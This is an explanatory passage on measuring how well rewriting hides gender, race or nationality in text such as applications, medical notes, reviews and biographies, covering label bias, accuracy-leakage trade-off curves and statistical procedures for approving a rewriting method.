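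The black-box embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the expert-defined measures did, but predicted the true scores worse. Combining both sets of features also improved predictions of the biased scores and worsened predictions of the true ones. An evaluator who had only the biased scores would therefore have chosen the wrong features. In repeat tests with other kinds of model, the expert-defined measures were still competitive on the biased scores when the added bias was small, so the embeddings' misleading advantage grows with the bias.

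According to Isley and colleagues, the reversal occurs because the officers score applicants almost entirely on things that the 396 measures capture. The other information in the embeddings therefore adds little about the true score, but it helps to distinguish men from women, which is useful for predicting a label that favours men.

The expert-defined measures have an advantage in predicting the admissions scores, which the researchers treated as the truth, because the researchers refined the measures with the same office that gave those scores. They looked for missing information when a preliminary model disagreed with the officers. A second test partly addresses this concern. The researchers added bias to the first-year quantitative grades of students who had enrolled in 2024, and models using the expert-defined measures again picked students with better actual grades. The researchers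 got similar results with the original admissions scores when the added bias favored white applicants.

The evidence still comes from one programme and from simulated bias. A model can also absorb bias through the weight it gives each measure. When the simulated bias favoured applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, subjects with more men, the models using expert-defined measures still treated male and female versions alike. But they learned to overvalue those subjects. The applicants they admitted eventually had lower true scores than those chosen by the black-box models. Rewriting that keeps an applicant's degree subject would allow the same mistake.

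### Race in redacted hospital notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Write It Like You See It* that label bias can pass through redacted medical notes. They collected nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York and removed explicit words for race. They also removed neighbourhoods and other place-related proxies from the New York notes. Models still identified the patient's race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

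The researchers then showed ten redacted Boston notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The physicians called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. But the researchers had chosen four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have done no better than the physicians on those ten. The survey shows that doctors find these notes hard to judge, but it isn't a fair comparison of doctors and models.

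For the last part of the study, Adam and colleagues invented a treatment and gave it to eligible White patients more often than to eligible Black patients. Race had no effect on who was eligible. They trained a model on the redacted notes, told it who was eligible, and compared its recommendations for the two groups:

- With a 10-point gap in treatment, such as 80% against 70%, the gap in recommendations was about 3 points.
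- With a 30-point gap, it was nearly 10 points.

The model passed on about a third of the bias each time. This fits the admissions study, where the inherited bias equals the bias in the labels multiplied by how clearly the text signals the group.

Later work supports the finding that notes reveal race, though none of the studies below repeats the treatment simulation. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined the internal features of two language models as they processed discharge summaries from the same Boston hospital. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet a single feature predicted whether the patient was Black or White with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. The feature responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening it made the models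 much more likely to say that a patient might become belligerent, and their written explanations never mentioned race.

*Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* reports an average AUC of 0.72 for predicting race or ethnicity from sleep-related keywords in the notes of 44,244 young patients. Wording probably explains part of such results, since *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients had higher odds of stigmatizing language in their notes. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A rewriter that replaces stigmatizing words can't remove this signal too, because changing a patient's recorded blood pressure would make the note wrong.

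### Working with a biased label

An evaluator who suspects label bias can look for a result that came after the decision, such as job performance or a confirmed diagnosis. This mostly requires waiting, and its main weakness is that results exist only for the people selected. The invented employer would get results for the 900 applicants it interviewed and never discover that 150 of the women it rejected were suitable. Of those interviewed, all 300 women but only 450 of the 600 men were suitable, so a classifier trained on their results could learn to favour women. Isley and colleagues had the same restriction when they used grades, which only enrolled students have. The employer could reduce the problem by interviewing a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject. Later results can be biased too, especially if they are a manager's ratings.

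Another option is to have experts rate the applications again, using written criteria and without seeing the original decision. If two experts each spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 applications, this takes about 670 hours. Rating 400 applications takes about 130 hours, but leaves a margin of error of roughly four percentage points on an accuracy of 80%. The experts may also share the employer's preferences, and agreement between them doesn't rule that out. Experts should work from a redacted original and give one rating for all versions of an application, because rating each rewritten version separately would let the rewriter influence the label. Redaction won't fully stop gender from influencing the ratings, as the 81.3% AUC for gender shows.

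The evaluator can train and test a classifier on these ratings to find out whether the rewritten text contains evidence of suitability. Four hundred ratings are probably too few for that, but they may be enough to test a classifier trained on the employer's past decisions, which would show what would happen if the employer automated those decisions.

Adding a bias of known size to the labels takes little more than computing time. The evaluator starts with a label that seems reasonably fair, alters it in favour of one group, trains on the altered version and tests on both. For the invented employer, the label could be whether someone has five years' experience, which 520 men and 480 women have. Suppose the evaluator changes "yes" to "no" for 288 of those women, and changes the same share in the training data. A classifier that judges experience perfectly but can't identify women now matches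 85.6% of the altered labels. One that can also identify women does better by predicting "no" for all of them, which matches 90.4%. On the unaltered labels, the first classifier scores 100% and the second 76%. If light rewriting beats heavy rewriting only on the altered labels, its advantage probably comes from gender information left in the text.

The planted bias has to be large enough to change predictions. If the evaluator changed the label for only 96 of the 480 women, "yes" would still be the best prediction for a woman with five years' experience, and the two classifiers would be equally accurate, though their log loss would differ. A larger weakness is that real bias may take a different form from the planted bias. The expert-defined measures protected against a direct advantage for men but not against one for economics graduates, and a simulation with only the direct advantage would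 not have shown this. The starting label may also be biased.

The evaluator can also compare results on several existing labels. Suppose heavily rewritten text predicts interview decisions much worse than lightly rewritten text does, but predicts experience and expert ratings about as well. The interview decisions then probably depend on something gendered that doesn't affect the other labels. The extra labels take time to collect, and they may share a bias if earlier employers discriminated too. Disagreement between labels also doesn't show which one is right. Choosing the main label in advance prevents the evaluator from trying labels until one makes the preferred rewriting look good.

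The shares of men and women that a classifier selects don't depend on the test labels, and Legast and colleagues confirmed that label bias in the test data leaves them unchanged. These shares can't show which applicants are suitable, but they take no extra work to report. After light rewriting, the invented employer's classifier still selects far more men than women, although equal numbers of each are suitable.

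## Comparing weaker and stronger rewriting

An evaluator can usually make a rewriter edit more or less, for example by deleting 50 gendered words or 5,000, adding more noise, or making the prompt stricter. Each setting produces a different version of the same applications, with its own outcome accuracy and attribute leakage. Plotting accuracy against leakage gives a *trade-off curve*, which shows how much accuracy is lost with each further step in hiding gender.

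### Discarding versions that lose on both scores

Here are six versions of the invented employer's applications. The figures are made up and come from retrained classifiers.

| Version | Accuracy on the interview decision | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 96% |
| Gendered words deleted | 91% | 82% |
| Light rewriting | 90% | 71% |
| Light rewriting by a second model | 88% | 75% |
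| Medium rewriting | 87% | 64% |
| Heavy rewriting | 82% | 61% |

The second model's light rewriting is worse than the first model's on both scores, so the employer can discard it. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard name *Pareto front* for the options that remain after such comparisons. Among these, improving one score means worsening the other. An option can be on the front and still do badly on one score. The untouched applications are on it because no other version predicts the decision better, and blank pages would be too, because nothing hides gender better.

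Going from light to medium rewriting lowers outcome accuracy by 3 points and makes gender 7 points harder to guess. Going from medium to heavy lowers outcome accuracy by another 5 points but makes gender only 3 points harder to guess.

If two versions differ by less than the margin of error, the evaluator should keep both. Each version's leakage score should come from the strongest of several guessers.

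### Removing up to 40,000 features from résumés

An early study, *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), drew this kind of curve using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. The data included each applicant's self-reported gender and the outcome label, which was whether the firm had called the applicant back.

Men and women often have different occupations, so a classifier could guess gender from job history alone. To limit this, the researchers paired each man's résumé, where possible, with a woman's that had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés, half from men and half from women.

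A word-count classifier predicted gender from the matched résumés with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered this to 0.78, and removing words such as "salesman" and "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made no visible difference. But BigBird, a language model built for long documents, reached 0.82 on the same stripped résumés.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature, usually a single word, affected BigBird's guesses. "Forklift" pointed to men, for example, and "ballet" to women. They removed the most revealing features from the test résumés, starting with 100 and ending with 40,000.

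| Features removed | Gender AUC | Gender AUC among applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict callbacks from the résumé and a few details of the job. Its performance began to decline only when gender AUC had fallen to about 0.7, somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 features. They call the screening model useless by the time gender is fully hidden.

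Gender is still far from hidden after the first part of the curve, where rewriting appears not to hurt callback prediction. BigBird's AUC for gender fell from 0.32 above chance to 0.20 above it, or 0.7, so more than 60% of the gender signal it could use was left. The later decline in callback prediction is also hard to interpret because, if the firms favoured one gender, some of the decline may have come from losing gender itself.

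### How retraining could change the curve

The researchers did not retrain either model as they removed features. They had chosen those features because the gender classifier relied on them, so its score was almost bound to fall. A retrained classifier could learn from words that the first one did not rely on, and gender AUC would probably be higher at every step. Retraining might also improve the screening model's score, since that model was trained on complete résumés but tested on résumés with thousands of different words missing.

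Suppose the fixed models score 0.64 on gender and 0.71 on callbacks with 20,000 features removed, and retrained models would score 0.74 and 0.75. Only the 0.64 is a real result. Retraining would then increase both leakage and accuracy at this point on the curve. If it helped the gender classifier most, the harmless part of the curve would end at a gender AUC above 0.7. Employers could remove more gender information than the study suggests before screening got worse if retraining helped the screening model most.

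For an employer that can't retrain its screening software, the relevant curve is the one measured with a retrained gender classifier and a fixed screening model. That curve would look worse than the published one.

### Four prompts for the same reviews

Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, used 10,000 Tripadvisor reviews of Disneyland parks by people from ten countries. The sensitive attribute was the reviewer's country, and the outcome was the star rating. They removed the names of people, places and organisations, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the reviews in four ways, each with a limit of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). They retrained their classifiers for every version of the reviews. The table gives the results for a classifier based on word counts.

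| Version | Accuracy on country | Accuracy on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Names removed | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| Simple English | 39.2% | 57.9% |
| Formal English | 36.9% | 57.8% |
| British English | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| Neutral English, without cues to nationality | 32.9% | 56.6% |

Measured against the 25% accuracy of always guessing the most common country, the neutral version kept about 31% of the country signal. All four rewritten versions are on the Pareto front, unlike the original and the version without names. However, the four rewritten versions differ in rating accuracy by about as much as repeated runs do. With the researchers' other classifier, a neural network, neutral English beat British English on both scores.

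Compared with the version without names, the formal prompt achieved nearly three quarters of the neutral prompt's drop, even though only the neutral prompt mentioned hiding nationality. Much of the effect therefore came from shortening and standardising the text. In the originals, about 13% of British reviewers wrote "queue", compared with 1% of Americans. After simplification, the word appeared in only about 1% of British reviews. Making every review sound British worked for a similar reason, because British phrases don't help identify British reviewers if every review contains them.

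The rating results are less impressive than they look because the paper gives no chance level for ratings. If 55% of the reviews had five stars, the classifier was barely better than always guessing "five", and its stable accuracy would be little evidence that the rewrites kept the reviewers' opinions. The researchers also found similar distributions of sentiment scores before and after rewriting, but individual reviews could still have changed sentiment.

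### Editing only words that reveal the attribute

A more selective rewriter might hide as much while changing less. Faustini, Tonni and colleagues (2025), in *IDT*, built one that works in three steps:

1. Train one classifier for the sensitive attribute and another for the outcome, and estimate which words in a text influence each.
2. Select the words that influence the attribute prediction but not the outcome prediction.
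3. Replace some of them with similar words of the same part of speech, and keep the version that most confidently fools the attribute classifier.

The researchers tested IDT on Trustpilot reviews, essays by learners of English, and lines from Shakespeare. They counted a rewrite as successful if a separate attribute classifier changed its prediction and an outcome classifier did not. They scored only texts that both classifiers had labelled correctly before rewriting. The last column shows the results with classifiers built on a different language model from those that guided the edits.

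| Attribute to hide | Outcome to keep | Outcome prediction kept | Successful rewrites | Successful against a different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's country | Rating | 100.0% | 61.7% | 39.5% |
| Reviewer's gender | Rating | 99.9% | 45.4% | 26.2% |
| Reviewer's age group | Rating | 99.5% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| Essay writer's native language | Topic | 97.2% | 44.9% | 42.1% |
| Old or modern style | Shakespeare play | 85.3% | 68.1% | 40.2% |

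IDT had the highest success rate on four of the five tasks. On the essays, ChatGPT did much better, at 80.1%, but it rewrote the sentences far more heavily. The fall in the last column suggests that many of IDT's edits rely on weaknesses specific to one kind of classifier. Faustini and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the rewritten texts. Doing so would probably lower the success rates further.

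Protecting the words that matter for the outcome made little difference when the outcome was easy to predict. Without that protection, the share of rating predictions kept in the gender test fell from 99.9% to 99.6%. When the classifier had to choose among 17 Shakespeare plays, the share of predictions kept fell from 85.3% to 75.7%.

Changing a classifier's prediction also doesn't necessarily hide the attribute. In one review, "the flowers my sister received" became "the flowers my wife received". The classifier's prediction of the reviewer's gender changed from female, with 97% confidence, to male, with 99% confidence. A reader who knew about such swaps might reverse the prediction to infer the original gender. The new sentence is also false, but the review's rating is unchanged, so outcome accuracy can't reveal the error.

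### Letting a language model search for the prompt

An evaluator can have a language model search for prompts instead of writing several by hand. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* describes a system that starts from one generic prompt. A language model tries the prompt on some texts, reads feedback on privacy and usefulness, and proposes a revision. The system drops any prompt that another beats on both scores and keeps revising the rest. Because it keeps several good prompts, one search can produce a whole trade-off curve between privacy and usefulness.

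For each of five tasks, the researchers used 111 examples to improve the prompts, another 111 to compare them, and the remaining texts for the final test. These are the results for four of the tasks with the open model Qwen3-30B. Higher scores are better, but they measure different things in each row.

| Texts | Privacy score | Usefulness score | Privacy, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
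|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | Sensitive passages masked | Similarity to the original | 36.2 → 92.3 | 54.0 → 56.2 |
| Synthetic Reddit posts | Failed guesses about the writer | Words shared with the original | 12.6 → 22.5 | 92.4 → 94.4 |
| Biographies | Failed guesses at the person's name | Occupation predicted correctly | 64.0 → 65.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Medical cases | Change in writing style | Diagnostic questions answered correctly | 3.5 → 24.6 | 58.6 → 45.9 |

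On the court judgments, the optimised prompt clearly beats the starting prompt on both scores. Rewriting the Reddit-style posts is the task closest to hiding an attribute such as gender, and there a language model could still guess the writer's details 77.5% of the time. In one example of what the better prompts do, Qwen changed "busy uni days", which revealed the writer's university education, to "busy weekdays", which hid it. Two other models wrote "school days" and "academic days", which did not hide it.

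The biographies also show that a method can be on the Pareto front and still produce text that few people could use. DP-Prompt, which paraphrases with random noise, scored 61.2 for privacy and 33.8 for usefulness with weaker noise, so the optimised prompt beats it on both. With stronger noise, DP-Prompt scored 82.1 and 13.2. No version in this comparison beats that on both scores, so it is on the front, but its biographies reveal the occupation only 13% of the time.

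The system returns the prompt with the highest unweighted average of privacy and usefulness. On the medical cases, that average rose from about 31 to 35, although the model answered far fewer diagnostic questions correctly. The model's diagnostic score on the unedited cases was 64.0, so a hospital that could tolerate a loss of at most 10 points could accept the starting prompt but not the optimised one. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not set such hard limits.

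### A hidden attribute does not guarantee fair decisions

Trade-off curves measure how well a text hides gender and predicts the outcome. They don't measure whether a classifier's mistakes fall equally on men and women. One common measure of that is the *gap in true positive rates*. For an employer, the true positive rate is the share of people who were really invited whom the classifier also picks:

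gap = true positive rate for men − true positive rate for women

Hiding gender can make this gap larger. Suppose the invented employer's rewritten applications hide gender completely, and a classifier picks 450 men and 450 women with as few mistakes as possible. All 450 men are among the 600 the employer invited, so the true positive rate for men is 75%. The 450 women include all 300 it invited, so the rate for women is 100% and the gap is −25 points. A perfect classifier reading the original applications would have no gap, even though its predictions would reveal something about gender.

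Equal true positive rates are guaranteed only if the rewritten text hides gender among people with the same outcome. If the invited men's applications are statistically indistinguishable from the invited women's, any classifier will pick the same share of each group. But if the employer's invitations were unfair, equal rates will be unfair too.

### Occupations in Bias in Bios

Occupation is less open to that objection, because it is a fact about the person. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They searched web pages for lines that began with a name followed by words such as "is a nurse", took the occupation from that sentence, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest of the biography. They inferred gender from the pronouns.

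A word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but some gaps remained large. Words such as "husband" and "women" still revealed gender, and classifiers could guess it from the stripped biographies with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The problem is not limited to the classifiers of 2019. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that large language models misjudge an occupation more often when the first name doesn't fit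 the stereotype, as with a pastor who has a strongly feminine name.

### Rewriting nurses' and surgeons' biographies

Soundararajan and Delany (2025) used these biographies in *GenWriter* to test whether rewriting narrows the gap. For each sentence about a woman, GenWriter looks for a similar sentence about a man to replace it, and vice versa. The replacement has placeholders for names, places and other details, which GPT-4o fills in from the original biography. If no sentence is similar enough, the original stays.

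The researchers rewrote 300 biographies, with equal numbers of male and female nurses and surgeons, and trained an occupation classifier on them. They tested it on 9,764 biographies that they had not rewritten. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the original 300 and another on versions that GPT-4o alone had rewritten, after they told it to write as someone of the other gender would.

| Training biographies | Average accuracy for the two occupations | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons |
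|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.55% | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone | 85.11% | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| GenWriter | 89.15% | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The classifier trained on the originals recognised female nurses better than male nurses, and male surgeons better than female surgeons. GenWriter reduced the gap by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. GPT-4o alone reduced the gaps by 44% and 12%, and lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. It also tended to add words such as "dedicated" and "highly skilled", which may carry gender associations.

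The exact percentages are uncertain. The gaps are rounded to two decimals, so the 62% could be anywhere from about 53% to 71%. The test set contains only 502 male nurses and 627 female surgeons, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly three points. Training on a different 300 biographies might also change the results, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The experiment also can't show that GenWriter hides gender. Soundararajan and Delany targeted subtler wording, kept names and pronouns, and did not test how well anyone could guess gender afterwards. They used the smaller gap as a sign that the rewriting had worked. That gap is good evidence that rewritten training data can make a classifier's mistakes more equal, which is useful even if the biographies still reveal gender.

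A classifier can narrow the gap by getting worse for everyone, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) tests four bias-reduction methods on the full set of occupations. One lowered a summary measure of the gaps from 15.65 to 11.98 points, but the average true positive rate fell from 80.6% to 73.4% for women and from 78.7% to 71.4% for men. Zhu and colleagues propose that a method should narrow the gap without lowering the rate for the group that started out worse off. None of the four did this for more than half of the occupations.

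GenWriter's results don't include separate rates for men and women. Most nurses in the test set are women and most surgeons are men. If GenWriter had narrowed the gaps by making the classifier worse for these larger groups, average accuracy would probably have dropped by more than 0.4 points. It is more likely that the gaps narrowed because the classifier recognised more male nurses and female surgeons.

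### Choosing a version

The employer has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, because the shape of a trade-off curve can't determine it. They should do this before seeing the scores, as with the margin for accuracy.

Choosing the best of many prompts can also make an unacceptable one appear acceptable. Suppose the employer will accept a loss of at most 4 points of outcome accuracy, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts that each really lose 4.5. With 2,000 test applications, chance shifts each measured loss by about 0.6 points. If those errors were independent, the prompt with the smallest measured loss would typically appear to lose only 3.4 points, which is within the employer's limit.

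Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues designed a procedure that avoids this. They used it to make language models run faster without losing too much accuracy, but it transfers easily to rewriting:

1. Set a limit for each score, and a small acceptable risk, such as 5%, of approving any version that breaks a limit.
2. On one set of applications, find the Pareto front and rank its versions by how convincingly they meet all the limits.
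3. On a second set, test the versions in that order, and stop as soon as one fails to show that it meets every limit.
4. Among the versions that passed, choose the one with the best score on whatever matters most. If none passed, approve none.

The evaluator fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5% error rate. If the evaluator instead tested 20 versions in any order and split the 5% equally among them, each test would get only 0.25%, and good versions would often fail.

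Suppose the invented employer sets its limits at a 4-point loss of outcome accuracy and 75% accuracy on gender. In the table at the start of this section, deleting gendered words leaves too much gender information, and medium and heavy rewriting lose too much accuracy. Only the first model's light rewriting meets both limits comfortably. The evaluator then tests it on 2,000 new applications, with these made-up results:

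| | Limit | Result on new applications | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outcome accuracy | 4 points | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Accuracy on gender | 75% | 72% | 73.7% |

Both upper bounds are below the limits, so the employer can approve the light rewriting. If the bound on gender had been 76%, the evaluator could not have made the rewriting pass by raising the limit or by trying new prompts on the same 2,000 applications. Another attempt would have required another fresh set of applications.

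Some limits cannot be met together. At this employer, because of the base-rate gap, predictions that are 88% accurate must make it possible to guess gender with at least 53% accuracy. A limit of 52% on gender would therefore rule out every version that loses 4 points of accuracy or less. The employer can also limit the gap in true positive rates and require that the rate for women not fall.

The second set has to be large enough to test whether the limits are met. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* used 125 medical cases for its final test, so the share of questions answered correctly has a margin of error of about nine points, too wide to confirm a 4-point limit. The second set should also resemble the applications the employer will receive. Last year's applications may differ from new ones if more applicants now write theirs with a language model. An update to the rewriting model would also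 require a new test.
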